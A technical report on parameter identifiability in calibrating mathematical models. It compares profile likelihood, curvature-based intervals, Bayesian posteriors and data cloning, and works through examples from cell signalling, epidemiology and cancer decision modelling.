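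The rate of entry into the nucleus, p₃, was practically non-identifiable. Its best value was about 0.32 and its lower limit about 0.07, but it had no upper limit. To find a measurement that would help constrain it, Raue and colleagues looked at the unobserved amounts along this profile. Paired and unpaired phosphorylated STAT changed in opposite directions, while the observed quantities stayed within their measurement errors. They therefore suggested measuring the share of phosphorylated STAT that is paired between 5 and 30 minutes after the start.

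They then tested the suggestion with hypothetical readings of 200 ± 20 nanomolar for the starting concentration and 0.90 ± 0.05 for the paired share at 20 minutes. Adding these readings made the interval for p₃ finite and the four parameters with flat profiles structurally identifiable. One of the four, the pairing rate p₂, was still practically non-identifiable.

Wang and Hao's re-analysis of the same pathway suggests why. They replaced the four parameters that trade off against one another with the three constant products and profiled those. All had finite confidence intervals except the product of p₂ and the starting amount, whose profile levelled off on the upper side. A product can therefore be structurally identifiable but practically non-identifiable. Measuring the starting amount would not help much with p₂ if the product has no upper limit.

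The two papers disagree about p₃, which Wang and Hao classify as identifiable, possibly because they used different thresholds. Raue and colleagues used a joint 68% threshold for all seven parameters, a rise in misfit of about 8.2. Wang and Hao plotted 68% and 95% thresholds, apparently for single parameters, in which case the 95% threshold is a rise of 3.84. If the profile of p₃ levels off between 3.84 and 8.2, both classifications are correct by their own criteria.

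Such plots are clear only if the parameters can trade off along a single curve. In the score model from the previous section, fixing the slope a still leaves the starting capability C and the difficulty D free to rise together, so the optimiser returns arbitrary values for both. One remedy is to fix two parameters at once and refit the rest at every point of a two-dimensional grid, as Xu did for the speed of travel and the rate of drifting. With 50 values of each parameter, this takes 2,500 refits, compared with 100 for two separate profiles.

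### Why local curvature misses open intervals

Most fitting programs calculate confidence intervals with a quicker method than profile likelihood. They measure how sharply the misfit curves at the best fit and assume that it follows a parabola with that curvature. They usually measure the curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which they compute from the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each parameter. If the model is linear in its parameters, the misfit is a parabola and the interval is correct.

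A parabola with any upward curvature eventually crosses every threshold, so it always gives a finite interval. In the growth example, the misfit levels off at 0.09, but the parabola keeps rising and gives a 95% interval for L of about −543 to 743. That interval includes impossible negative ceilings and excludes L = 1,000, which fits almost perfectly.

The result also depends on which form of the parameter the program fits. If it fits the logarithm of L, the same method gives an interval for L from about 0.16 to 62,000. If it fits 1/L, the interval for 1/L runs from about −0.05 to 0.07. This includes zero, which means no ceiling, so the modeller would notice the problem. That happens only because the model is nearly linear in 1/L. The profile likelihood gives the same interval for L whether the program fits L, its logarithm or 1/L.

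The JAK-STAT data show the same error. The curvature-based interval for p₃ had an upper limit of about 1.4, but the profile likelihood interval had no upper limit. Curvature also gave finite intervals for the four structurally non-identifiable parameters, but those were more than 60 orders of magnitude wide, so the problem was obvious. It was harder to notice for p₃ because the interval looked ordinary.

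Wieland and colleagues compared profile likelihood with curvature-based intervals on parameters from published models in synthetic biology. The curvature interval was too wide for one parameter and too narrow for another. The curvature method also gave a finite interval to one practically non-identifiable parameter and made another look structurally non-identifiable, because the likelihood had so little curvature at that parameter's best value. The last mistake could lead a modeller to rewrite the equations when more of the same data would help.

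Wang and Hao try to improve the local method without the extra computation of profiling. The Fisher matrix uses only first derivatives of the model output, while the full curvature of the misfit also includes second derivatives, each multiplied by the gap between the model and the data at that point. They show that these second-derivative terms can matter a great deal in directions the data constrain weakly. In a model of HIV infection fitted to the amount of virus in one patient's blood, Fisher intervals were 25 to 31 times as wide as those from a sampling method that does not rely on local curvature. Intervals from the full curvature agreed with the sampling method to within about 2%. For a second patient, both local methods agreed with the sampling method to within about 11%.

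A profile likelihood can also show that a parameter is constrained when the Fisher information about it is zero. Suppose the output is θ² and the best value of θ is 0. The first derivative there is zero, so the Fisher matrix puts no limit on θ. But if a reading changes from 0 to 0.01, the estimate moves only to 0.1 or −0.1. The shift grows with the square root of the change in the data, so small errors affect the estimate more than usual, though θ is still constrained.

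Neither improvement helps with the growth example. The readings lie exactly on the curve, leaving no gaps between model and data, so the full curvature equals the Fisher matrix. The first derivatives are also nonzero. The interval for L stays at −543 to 743, because the open end depends on the shape of the misfit far from the best fit. Wang and Hao describe their criterion as local for this reason. In the JAK-STAT model, the criterion ranked the product of p₂ and the starting amount as the least stable combination, but it could not show that the product's confidence interval had no upper end.

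### Reducing an interval to one number

Modellers with dozens of parameters often want a summary they can compare across models. Karami and colleagues propose the Practical Identifiability Index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the confidence interval's upper end to its lower end. An interval from 2 to 20 has an index of 1, whatever the units. If the lower end is zero, they define the index as infinite.

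As rules of thumb, they call a parameter tightly constrained if the index is below 0.1, meaning the upper end is at most about 1.26 times the lower, and poorly constrained if the index is 1 or more. The index cannot detect structural non-identifiability, so they recommend checking for that separately.

Karami and colleagues computed their intervals with a parametric bootstrap. They fitted the model, simulated 300 new datasets from the fitted curve, refitted the model to each, and took the range of the middle 95% of the estimates. They repeated this for 500 simulated epidemics in each setting. The longest stretch of data tightly constrained 104 of the 135 combinations of model, parameter, noise type and set of estimated parameters. But in 27 of those 104, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The simulated data came from the same models that were fitted, so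 real data, which no model describes exactly, could well give worse results.

A bootstrap interval can also be finite only because the program searched a limited range. In the growth example, a program that never tries ceilings above 1,000 would report an upper end of at most 1,000 and an index of about 2. Raising the search limit to 100,000 could increase the index to about 4 with the same data. A prior distribution can limit a Bayesian interval in the same way.

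This matters in the index's one application to real data, daily influenza cases in San Francisco in 1918. Karami and colleagues restricted the final size of the epidemic to between 28,310 and 30,000, a range based on the complete outbreak. With those limits, the index for the final size could not exceed 0.025, even with 20 days of data. They therefore reported results only for the two growth parameters, noting that these depend on the restriction.

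Whether the same data determine a parameter can also depend on the assumed noise. Karami and colleagues fitted the transmission, incubation, reporting and recovery rates of a model with unreported infections to the case counts. With Poisson noise, a common choice, all four rates had finite intervals after 63 days. With a noise model that allows more day-to-day scatter, the interval for the recovery rate extended down to zero and the rate's index was infinite.

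### When the profile itself is wrong

A profile is accurate only if every refit converges. If the optimiser stops too early at some value of the fixed parameter, the misfit there is too high, so the interval can be too narrow and the parameter can look better determined than it is. If the profile drops below the misfit of the original calibration, that calibration missed the best fit and needs to be redone.

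A profile jumps when the refits switch from one local optimum to another. In the JAK-STAT study, the profiles of p₃ and p₄ jumped in this way far from the best fit. Small steps make it easier for the optimiser to follow the right optimum, and starting each refit from several points helps to find others. Karami and colleagues started every fit of their original data from 30 points.

Search limits can also distort a profile. A parameter that has reached its limit can no longer compensate for changes in the profiled parameter, so the misfit rises for a reason unrelated to the data. Raue and colleagues' program stops by default when this happens.

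Refitting the model for the JAK-STAT profiles took about a minute per parameter on a 2009 computer. In a test on a chain of reactions, total computing time grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.6 or 1.8, so doubling the number of parameters about tripled the time. Modellers can run the profiles in parallel and skip parameters that don't affect their question. Profiling very large models may still take too long, which is why Wang and Hao are looking for a local substitute.

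Some studies also replace the statistical threshold with an arbitrary one. *Threshold Geometry, Bifurcation, and Data-Driven Analysis of a Vaccination-Treatment Model* (Ahmad and Bhadauria, 2026) calibrated a model of hepatitis B in India to four figures: the share of people infected in 2015 and in 2020, and the rates of new infections and deaths in 2023. The 2015 figure was used as the starting value, so only three remained to determine six unknown parameters. Six fits from different starting points all matched the figures almost perfectly, but their values for the transmission parameter ranged from about 0.36 to 1.45.

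For their profiles, they accepted every parameter value whose misfit was at most ten times the minimum. This threshold does not depend on the uncertainty of the data. The calibration has more unknowns than figures, so an exact fit is probably possible, in which case the reported minimum mostly shows where the optimiser stopped. The paper gives two minimum misfits for the same calibration, 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁸. They used the second, which gives a threshold that accepts all six fits, whereas a threshold based on the first would reject five of them. If each figure had an error of 10% and equal weight, the usual 95% threshold would be almost 100,000 times higher than the one they used, and the intervals could be much wider.

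Two of the intervals also end exactly at the best-fit value, which is the upper limit for the vaccination rate and the lower limit for the rate of deaths from the disease. Misfit normally rises gradually on both sides of a minimum, so an interval that ends there suggests that a refit failed or the search reached a limit.

Ahmad and Bhadauria used the profiles to examine R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when the disease is first introduced. In their model, the disease persists if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Their best fit gives 1.17. Along the profile of the transmission parameter, R₀ ranges from 0.31 to 1.18, so the calibration does not determine whether the disease persists, as they acknowledge. They describe the result along the profile of the vaccination rate as comparatively robust, because R₀ stays between 1.18 and 1.47 there. But that profile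 contains only the best refit at each vaccination rate. It omits other fits that meet the threshold, including those with R₀ below 1 that appear in the profiles of the other parameters. To find the range of R₀ that the data allow, they would have to profile R₀ itself.

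## What a posterior distribution reveals and what it can hide

Bayesian calibration starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the modeller believes about the parameters before seeing the data. The modeller multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to total 1. The result is the posterior, which describes what the modeller should believe after seeing the data. Modellers usually report a marginal posterior for each parameter, found by averaging over the others. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the probability in the marginal posterior.

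A prior is proper if its total probability is 1. A flat prior over all real numbers is improper, because the area under it is infinite. If the prior is proper and the likelihood is bounded, their product has a finite total and the posterior is proper, even if the likelihood doesn't depend on one of the parameters. If the prior treats that parameter as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The software will still print a mean and a credible interval for it, in the same format as for parameters the data determine. A profile likelihood for the same parameter would be flat and would give no finite confidence interval.

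### A sum whose parts stay unknown

Suppose we can measure only the sum a + b, and we find that it is almost exactly 2. No amount of such data can determine a and b individually. We give a and b independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b give a = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2. Under the prior, s and d are independent and each has variance 2, so measuring s = 2 does not change the distribution of d. After the measurement, a = 1 + d/2 and b = 1 − d/2. The posterior of a therefore has mean 1 and variance 1/2, and a and b are perfectly negatively correlated.

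The variance of a has halved even though a is not identifiable. Someone looking only at the marginal posteriors would see both means move from 0 to 1 and both 95% intervals shrink from about 3.9 to 2.8 units wide, and might conclude that the data had partly determined each parameter. But a could narrow only because the prior makes extreme values of b improbable. If a were −3, b would have to be 5. Different priors give very different answers from the same measurement:

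| Prior standard deviation of a | Prior standard deviation of b | Posterior mean of a | Posterior standard deviation of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 7.07 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.10 |

In the last row, a looks precisely measured, but only because the modeller assumed that b was close to zero.

Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, give a biological example in which the data determine a difference rather than a sum. Cells divide at rate r and die at rate δ, and growth slows as the population approaches a limit. Counts of living cells determine r − δ and that limit, but not r or δ separately. In a posterior for this model, r and δ would be positively correlated.

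### Lindley's remark and the replies

In 1971 the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". His reason, which Gustafson reprints with the remark in *Concluding Thoughts*, is that if a parameter does not appear in the likelihood, the data do not change its distribution given the other parameters. Its marginal distribution can still change if the prior links it to the other parameters, because the data change beliefs about those.

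In the example, d does not appear in the likelihood. When a and b have equal prior variances, d is independent of s, so measuring s leaves the variance of d at 2. If the prior standard deviations are instead 1 for a and 10 for b, then s and d both depend mostly on b, so they are strongly correlated under the prior. Measuring s then reduces the variance of d from 101 to about 4. Lindley also pointed out that when the association in the prior is strong enough, data that do not involve a parameter can be very informative about it.

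Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that a proper prior always makes the analysis possible but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about some quantities, whose marginal prior and posterior are identical. In our example, one such quantity is a − b when the priors are equal, and 100a − b when b has the wider prior. There is always such a quantity, but which one it is depends on the prior.

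*Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) reviews the debate and shows that we learn from the data only through the identified part of the model, here a + b. Any change in our beliefs about a comes from combining what we learned about the sum with what we had already assumed. The paper also quotes Joseph Kadane's view that identification is a property of the likelihood and is therefore the same for Bayesians and everyone else.

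These positions are compatible. The posterior is a correct summary for someone who holds the prior, as Lindley claimed, but it can mislead a reader who thinks the interval for a comes from the measurement. More data will not correct a badly chosen prior on a. The prior's influence on an identifiable parameter normally fades as data accumulate, but the variance of a in the example never falls below 1/2.

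A very vague prior does not solve the problem. San Martín and González report a warning by Gelfand and Sahu that very informative priors will dominate the inference, while nearly improper ones produce badly behaved posteriors. If a and b both have flat priors over all real numbers, their posterior is improper. Gelfand and Sahu (1999), in *Identifiability, Improper Priors and Gibbs Sampling for Generalized Linear Models*, show that the output of a sampler run on an improper posterior can still support inference about certain unknowns. In our example, the sampled values of a and b would drift without limit while their sum stayed close to 2.

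A modeller could instead set b = 0, which makes a identifiable. *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) questions whether changing a model for this purpose is always a good idea, and compares identifiable models with non-identifiable ones that have crude priors. Suppose the true values are a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. Setting b = 0 gives the wrong value, a = 2, with almost no uncertainty. Keeping b with a standard normal prior gives a 95% interval for a from about −0.4 to 2.4, which is wide but contains the true value. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) likewise argues that sampling from the unidentified model is sometimes better than adding identifying assumptions. It also shows that in some models a prior can identify a parameter, in the Bayesian sense, that the likelihood does not.

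### Comparing priors and posteriors

Many modellers look for undetermined parameters by inspecting the shape of the posterior. *Quantifying the effect of phenotype on clustering behaviour in melanoma* (2026) first establishes that its model is structurally identifiable, then treats a posterior that is broad or lacks a single peak as a sign that the data constrain a parameter poorly. Checking structural identifiability first is sensible because a structurally non-identifiable parameter can still have a narrow posterior with one peak, as the parameter *a* does in the last row of the table.

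Plotting the prior and posterior together shows whether beliefs have changed, but it can mislead about whether a parameter is identifiable. *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), a contribution to a statistics blog, points out that the posterior of a non-identifiable parameter can differ from its prior, as happened with the parameter *a*, and that the posterior of an identifiable parameter can overlap heavily with its prior if the prior was already informative and the data only confirm it.

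This ambiguity remains even when the change is measured more precisely. An earlier post on the same blog, *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), suggests measuring identifiability by the amount of information in the shift from prior to posterior. Wang and Hao define Bayesian identifiability using credible intervals from the prior and the posterior, together with a tolerance for precision. Under their definition, whether a parameter is identifiable depends on the prior and the tolerance as well as on the data.

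The 2022 discussion also describes two measures by Xie and Carlin. The first is how much we could ever learn about a parameter from data of this kind, and the second is how much is left to learn after the data we have. The second is useful here because, after an almost exact measurement of a + b, the standard deviation of a is still 0.71, yet more measurements of the sum would be a waste of money because they could teach us almost nothing more about a.

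A more direct check is to change the prior and refit. In the table, making both priors ten times as wide also makes the posterior of a ten times as wide, while the uncertainty about a + b stays at the measurement error. The posterior mean of a does not change, so a modeller who compared only the means would miss the problem. Moving the centre of a prior would reveal it. Centring the prior for a on 5, with both standard deviations at 1, raises the posterior mean of a from 1 to 3.5.

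Refitting also exposes practical non-identifiability. In the growth example from the previous section, three early readings gave no upper limit for the ceiling L. With flat priors for the midpoint m and the logarithm of L, and with L restricted to between 10 and 100,000, the posterior median of L is about 1,200. Raising the prior's upper limit to 10 billion increases the median to about 400,000. The true ceiling is 100, which is also the best fit in both cases.

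### Ridges and slow chains

A joint plot of two parameters' posterior can show a dependence that their marginal posteriors hide. For a and b, it shows a thin ridge along the line a + b = 2. The sum a + b, which varies across the ridge, is identifiable, but only the prior limits the values along the ridge.

Pairwise plots become less useful as the number of parameters grows. If the data determine only the sum of three parameters with independent standard normal priors, the posterior correlation between any two of them is −0.5. With ten parameters it is only about −0.11, so every pairwise plot looks like a nearly round cloud, although the sum is known almost exactly. The modeller then has to search the whole posterior for combinations that vary much less than they did under the prior. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) gives two examples where using the full joint posterior eases some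 of the difficulties caused by poor identifiability. The paper also argues that modellers who keep expanding a model should expect to lose identifiability, falsifiability or both.

Ridges also make computation harder. Few realistic posteriors have a formula, so modellers sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This method produces a chain of parameter values, each depending on the one before. If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Two statistics help modellers judge whether it has run for long enough. R-hat compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each, and approaches 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain's correlated ones.

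Suppose the measurement error of a + b is 0.01, and a simple sampler updates a and b in turn, holding the other fixed. Each update can then move only about 0.01 along a ridge more than a hundred times that long, so after 100,000 rounds the effective sample size for a is only about ten. A modeller who notices this may then discover that a and b are not separately identifiable.

But a better sampler would remove the warning without solving the problem. If the program samples a + b and a − b instead, its draws are nearly independent and R-hat is close to 1. The program then computes the posterior of a accurately, but that posterior depends on the prior as much as before.

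Slow or failed convergence doesn't prove non-identifiability either. A comment quoted in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* lists other causes, including bad starting values, too few iterations and poor tuning. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) says only that a lack of convergence suggests non-identifiability, which seems right.

### Copying the data

Data cloning shows how much of a posterior comes from the prior. The modeller calculates the posterior as if K independent experiments had all produced the same data. As Campbell and Lele (2013) explain in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, this raises the likelihood to the power K, so as K grows, the likelihood overwhelms the prior wherever one parameter value fits better than another. If a single set of values fits best, the posterior concentrates on it and the variances shrink to zero. If a continuous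 range of values fits equally well, the posterior spreads over that range in proportion to the prior, and some variances stay positive.

Here is the result for a single reading of a + b with an error variance of 1, again with standard normal priors:

| Copies of the reading | Variance of a | Variance of a + b | Variance of a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 2 |
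| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

With one copy of the data, a and a + b have the same variance and look equally well determined. With 100 copies, the variance of a + b is clearly smaller. The copies add no new evidence, so this smaller variance understates the real uncertainty in a + b. For an identifiable parameter, multiplying the variance by K, the number of copies, gives the usual large-sample variance of the best-fit estimate.

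Campbell and Lele turn this into a test by repeating the calculation with several very different priors. They first check that adding more copies no longer changes the posterior means. If the means then differ between priors by more than the random error of the sampling, the parameter is not estimable.

They applied the test to experiments on nylon production, using four sets of priors and 500, 750 and 1,000 copies of the data. Four reaction parameters passed, with p-values for the effect of the prior between 0.27 and 0.86. Two others, α and β, which control how water's effect on the reaction varies with temperature, failed with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁹. Joint plots showed no ridge between them. The priors had confined the analysis to a region where the term containing α and β was practically zero, so neither affected the output. In another region both parameters are locally identifiable,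 though almost perfectly correlated because the experiments covered a narrow range of temperatures. The failure therefore applies only to the region the priors covered.

Cloning cannot show whether the real data are good enough to constrain a parameter. In the growth example, with thousands of copies of the three readings, the posterior for the ceiling L would narrow around 100. The modeller would correctly conclude that L is structurally identifiable, but its confidence interval from the single real set of readings is still unbounded.

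Using too few copies can also leave the answer unclear. *Assessing Ecosystem State Space Models* (2021) compared posteriors from one copy and 25 copies of data on carbon exchange between an ecosystem and the air. One parameter was identifiable from data on carbon uptake by photosynthesis, but with data on net carbon exchange, its posterior stayed nearly uniform even with 25 copies. The study classifies the parameter as probably identifiable in principle but not estimable from the net exchange data. A structurally non-identifiable parameter could produce the same flat posterior, and 25 copies may be too few to distinguish the two cases.

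### Where profiles and posteriors disagree

A profile likelihood records the best fit at each value of a parameter, while a marginal posterior adds up the probability of all the fits at that value. The two can have different shapes even with flat priors.

In the earlier example of the line y = a + bcx, suppose the slope bc is measured as 2 with a small error, and b and c have flat priors between 0 and 10. The profile of b is flat from 0.2 to 10, because c can always adjust to make the product 2. But the range of c that keeps the product equally close to 2 is only a tenth as wide when b is 5 as when b is 0.5. The posterior density of b is therefore proportional to 1/b, and is ten times as high at 0.5 as at 5. The probability that b is below 1.4 rises from 14% under the prior to 50% under the posterior, although no value of b between 0.2 and 10 fits better than any other.

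This shape also depends on the scale. The posterior density of log b is flat, whereas the profile is flat on either scale.

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, found a disagreement of this kind in real data. Their model describes how the hormone erythropoietin binds to its receptor on a cell, enters the cell and is recycled or broken down. It has ten unknown parameters, nine of them of interest. The initial data covered only the hormone outside the cell and on its membrane. Profiles showed that four of the nine were structurally non-identifiable, two practically non-identifiable and three identifiable.

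With unbounded flat priors the posterior was improper, so they restricted each parameter to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ to make sampling possible. The samples broadly agreed with the profiles for an identifiable parameter and for a structurally non-identifiable one. The two differed for the practically non-identifiable parameter k_t, the rate at which cells take in receptors with no hormone attached. The best fit was at about 0.016 per minute, but most samples were above 1, where the profile had a long plateau.

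After the researchers added measurements of the hormone inside the cell and direct measurements of three parameters, all the parameters became identifiable, and the profiles and samples agreed. The new estimate of k_t was about 0.033 per minute, close to the old best fit and far below most of the old samples. Raue and colleagues conclude that sampling can mislead when parameters are non-identifiable, even if the posterior is proper.

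The sampler probably worked correctly. It had converged, and it reported the posterior that follows from an artificial prior extending far into the plateau. The study doesn't show that the best fit is generally reliable in such cases, because the initial profile did not exclude values on the plateau. But the profile did show that the interval was open, whereas the histogram of samples made high values look well supported.

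The study also illustrates why convergence is a poor test of identifiability. A simple sampler failed to converge both before and after the new measurements, although every parameter was identifiable afterwards. A sampler that adapts to the local shape of the posterior converged both times.

Raue and colleagues recommend profiling first, using the profiles to design experiments that resolve the non-identifiability, and only then sampling. Sampling is still useful then because it carries the uncertainty of all the parameters into the predictions. This order also saves time. With the initial data, the profiles took about five minutes and a million samples took about 18.5 hours. With the additional data, profiling took about one minute and sampling about 20 minutes.

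### Both methods on a model of the cell cycle

Profiles and posteriors agree when the data are informative enough. Nixson, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability Under Limited Experimental Data in Age-Structured Models*, used both on a model of how cancer cells grow and divide. Cells grow in phase G1, copy their DNA in phase S, and prepare to divide and then do so in phase G2/M. The time in each phase is a fixed minimum plus a random delay that follows a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, so the three phases have nine parameters in total.

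The data were nine repeated measurements of the share of colon cancer cells in each phase during steady growth. The experiment did not distinguish resting cells from those in G1, so Nixson and colleagues simulated the resting share from published figures. They assumed that the population doubles every 22 hours, and took the minimum length and relative variability of each phase from another cell line. This left only the three shape parameters to estimate, because the rates follow from them.

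Each shape parameter had a marginal posterior with one symmetric peak, close to the value from an ordinary least-squares fit. R-hat was below 1.0003 for every parameter (the recommended maximum is 1.01), and the effective sample sizes were above 17,000 (the recommended minimum is 400). The profiles also gave finite intervals for all three shape parameters. The paper's formula lets the log-likelihood fall by 3.84, twice the usual amount for a 95% interval, but this widens the intervals and so does not weaken the finding. The paper gives upper limits for the flat priors that would exclude the best-fit shape parameters for S and G2/M, probably because of a misprint.

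Both methods used the same likelihood, so their agreement shows that the data determine the shape parameters, given the other assumptions. It does not show that the estimates are correct, because the true values are unknown and the borrowed phase lengths may not suit these cells.

Without the borrowed figures, the phase shares determine only three combinations of the nine parameters. These combinations place the average length of G1 between 4.23 and 4.60 hours but leave its variance much less certain. Adding the relative variability of each phase narrows the average to within 0.002 hours and the variance to within 0.03, even though the shape parameter and the minimum length can still vary considerably. Nixson and colleagues conclude that the phase shares alone are enough for a modeller who needs only the average length.

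Simulating treatment takes more than the steady shares of cells in each phase of the cell cycle, because radiotherapy and some chemotherapies kill more cells in certain phases and so disturb those shares. Nixson and colleagues simulated a population that started entirely in G1, using two sets of parameters that give the same steady shares. The population returned to those shares after about three days with one set and about ten with the other. A Bayesian calibration to the shares alone would produce a proper posterior for all nine parameters, but its forecast of the recovery time would depend heavily on the priors. The recovery time matters because doctors may give the next dose within days.

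## Effects on predictions and decisions in medicine and epidemiology

A model may still be useful when calibration does not determine all of its parameters. The doctor or health ministry using it usually wants a prediction, and some predictions hardly depend on the undetermined parameters. Others depend on them so strongly that two equally good fits support opposite decisions.

### When undetermined parameters do little harm

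The best-known evidence that a model can predict well despite uncertain parameters comes from models of the chemistry inside cells. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007) examined a collection of published models. In every one, the data constrained some combinations of parameters many powers of ten more tightly than others. They call such models sloppy. In a model of how cells respond to growth factors, fitting all the parameters together left the individual values very uncertain but still gave well-constrained predictions. Measuring the parameters directly would have matched this only if the measurements were extremely precise and covered nearly all of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore advise modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameters.

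The algebra behind this is short. Near the best fit, the Fisher information matrix has a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The data determine the position along direction vᵢ with a standard deviation of 1/√λᵢ. If g is the vector of changes in the prediction per unit change in each parameter, then

variance of the prediction ≈ Σ (g·vᵢ)²/λᵢ

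A tiny λᵢ adds little uncertainty to a prediction if g·vᵢ is small enough. Suppose the data determine one combination of parameters with a standard deviation of 0.01 and another with a standard deviation of 10. A prediction that changes by 1 per unit of the first combination and by 0.001 per unit of the second has a standard deviation of about 0.014. Another prediction from the same fitted model, which changes by 1 per unit of the second combination, has a standard deviation of at least 10.

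A prediction is safe if it barely changes across all the parameter sets that fit. A model's sloppiness doesn't guarantee this, so modelers have to check each prediction.

*Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification* presents a model that predicts deaths after hip-fracture surgery. The model's frailty scores overlap heavily with one another, as do its nutritional indices. The overlap among the nutritional indices multiplied the variance of their coefficients by 139 to 277, and therefore their standard errors by roughly 12 to 17. Although the coefficients were unstable, the predicted one-year death rates did not differ significantly from the observed rates across risk groups.

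A surgeon could use these predictions to sort patients by risk, as long as future patients show the same overlap between scores. The surgeon can't learn from the coefficients whether improving one nutritional index would save lives. Even stable coefficients might not show this, since poor nutrition can accompany a fatal illness without causing the death.

A model can predict the effects of some interventions even when they act on a parameter that the data don't determine. *Parameter estimation for multistage clonal expansion models from cancer incidence data* describes cancer as a series of changes in cells. In its three-stage model, two factors that govern how normal cells become initiated cells, an early stage of cancer, have infinite confidence intervals, but the data determine their product well. For pancreatic cancer, the product is estimated at 0.0235, with a 95% interval from 0.0223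 to 0.0249, according to *Correction* (Brouwer, Meza and Eisenberg, 2017), which replaced intervals based on a wrong threshold. A measure that halves one factor halves the product whatever the factor's value, so the model can predict the effect on incidence. If the measure instead lowers the factor by a fixed amount, the effect depends on the factor's original value, which the data don't determine.

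Forecasts can also fail when there is no intervention. *Complexity in Mathematical Models of Public Health Policies* demonstrates this with 30 years of simulated data on cervical lesions in a fictional group of young women. The model that generated the data fit the first 20 years acceptably with many combinations of progression and regression rates, and one of those combinations forecast the remaining years badly. The forecast failed because the first 20 years of data didn't determine the rates, even though the equations were correct. The article instead presents the failure as overfitting. One example doesn't establish how often such forecasts fail.

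### Profiling a prediction

A modeller can check whether a prediction is safe by computing its prediction profile, as in the growth example. This involves holding the prediction at a series of values and refitting all the parameters each time. The modeller can hold the prediction at a value by adding an invented reading of that value, with a very small error, to the data before refitting. The invented reading is then left out when computing the misfit.

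For the line y = a + bcx from the beginning of the report, with a fixed at 1 and bc at 2, the profile of y at x = 10 has a sharp minimum at 21. If an intervention raises b by one unit, the slope becomes 2 + c. The profile of this new slope is flat above 2 because c can be any positive number.

In the hepatitis B study, profiling the vaccination rate missed fits with R₀ below 1. Profiling the prediction itself avoids this problem and requires only one profile per prediction, however many parameters the model has.

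When a model is used to choose between options, the quantity to profile is the difference in their predicted outcomes. Two fits may predict exactly the same survival time without treatment but different increases in survival time with treatment.

### One survival curve and two treatment benefits

In *Nonidentifiability in Model Calibration and Implications for Medical Decision Making* (2018), Alarid-Escudero, MacLehose and colleagues calibrated a cancer model to a single observed metric, relative survival, which compares patients' survival with that of similar people without the cancer. The model has three states: no evidence of disease, metastatic cancer, and death from cancer. Its two unknown parameters are the probability of developing metastases and the probability of dying once they are present.

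Two parameter sets fitted the survival curve about equally well, but when Alarid-Escudero and colleagues used them to estimate the benefit of a hypothetical treatment, one gave 0.67 extra years of life and the other 0.31. If the treatment cost $50,000 per patient, each year of life gained would cost about $75,000 according to the first set and about $161,000 according to the second. An insurer willing to pay up to $100,000 per year of life gained would fund the treatment in the first case and refuse it in the second. The researchers claim only that the difference could influence the optimal decision.

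A tutorial by DARTH, a group that teaches decision modelling, uses the same three-state model with hypothetical data, and its equations show where the second solution comes from. Let p be the probability of metastasis in each cycle of the model and q the probability of death in each cycle after metastasis. The share of patients alive after t cycles is

S(t) = [q(1 − p)ᵗ − p(1 − q)ᵗ]/(q − p)

Exchanging p and q changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so S(t) stays the same. The survival curve depends only on the sum of the time to metastasis and the time from metastasis to death. The tutorial's search from 100 starting points found both solutions, with log-likelihoods equal to four decimal places. Seven of the ten best runs ended at one and three at the other. A modeller who ran the search once would have seen a good fit without learning that a second solution existed.

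The table uses the tutorial's two solutions to compare two hypothetical drugs. One drug lowers the probability of metastasis by 20%, and the other lowers the probability of death after metastasis by 20%. The gains are calculated over an unlimited time horizon, assuming no deaths from other causes.

| | Early spread | Late spread |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of metastasis per cycle | 0.124 | 0.048 |
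| Probability of death per cycle after metastasis | 0.048 | 0.124 |
| Alive after 10 cycles | 83% | 83% |
| Alive and free of metastases after 10 cycles | 26% | 61% |
| Average survival without treatment | 28.8 cycles | 28.8 cycles |
| Gain from the drug against metastasis | 2.0 cycles | 5.2 cycles |
| Gain from the drug against death after metastasis | 5.2 cycles | 2.0 cycles |

The better drug is the one that acts on the slower step, but the survival curve can't show which step is slower. If both solutions are given equal weight, the two drugs have the same expected gain of 3.6 cycles. Learning which solution is correct would raise the expected gain to 5.2 cycles, an increase of 1.6 cycles per patient.

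Alarid-Escudero and colleagues detected the problem in two ways. The likelihood profile of each parameter had two peaks, as the exchange of p and q would lead us to expect. They also calculated a collinearity index, which measures how nearly the effects of small parameter changes cancel. *Quantifying Parameter Interdependence in Stochastic Discrete Models of Biochemical Systems* defines it by scaling each column of the sensitivity matrix to length 1 and taking

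index = 1/√λ

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the scaled matrix multiplied by its own transpose. With two parameters, the index is 1 if their effects on the output are unrelated and infinite if they are proportional.

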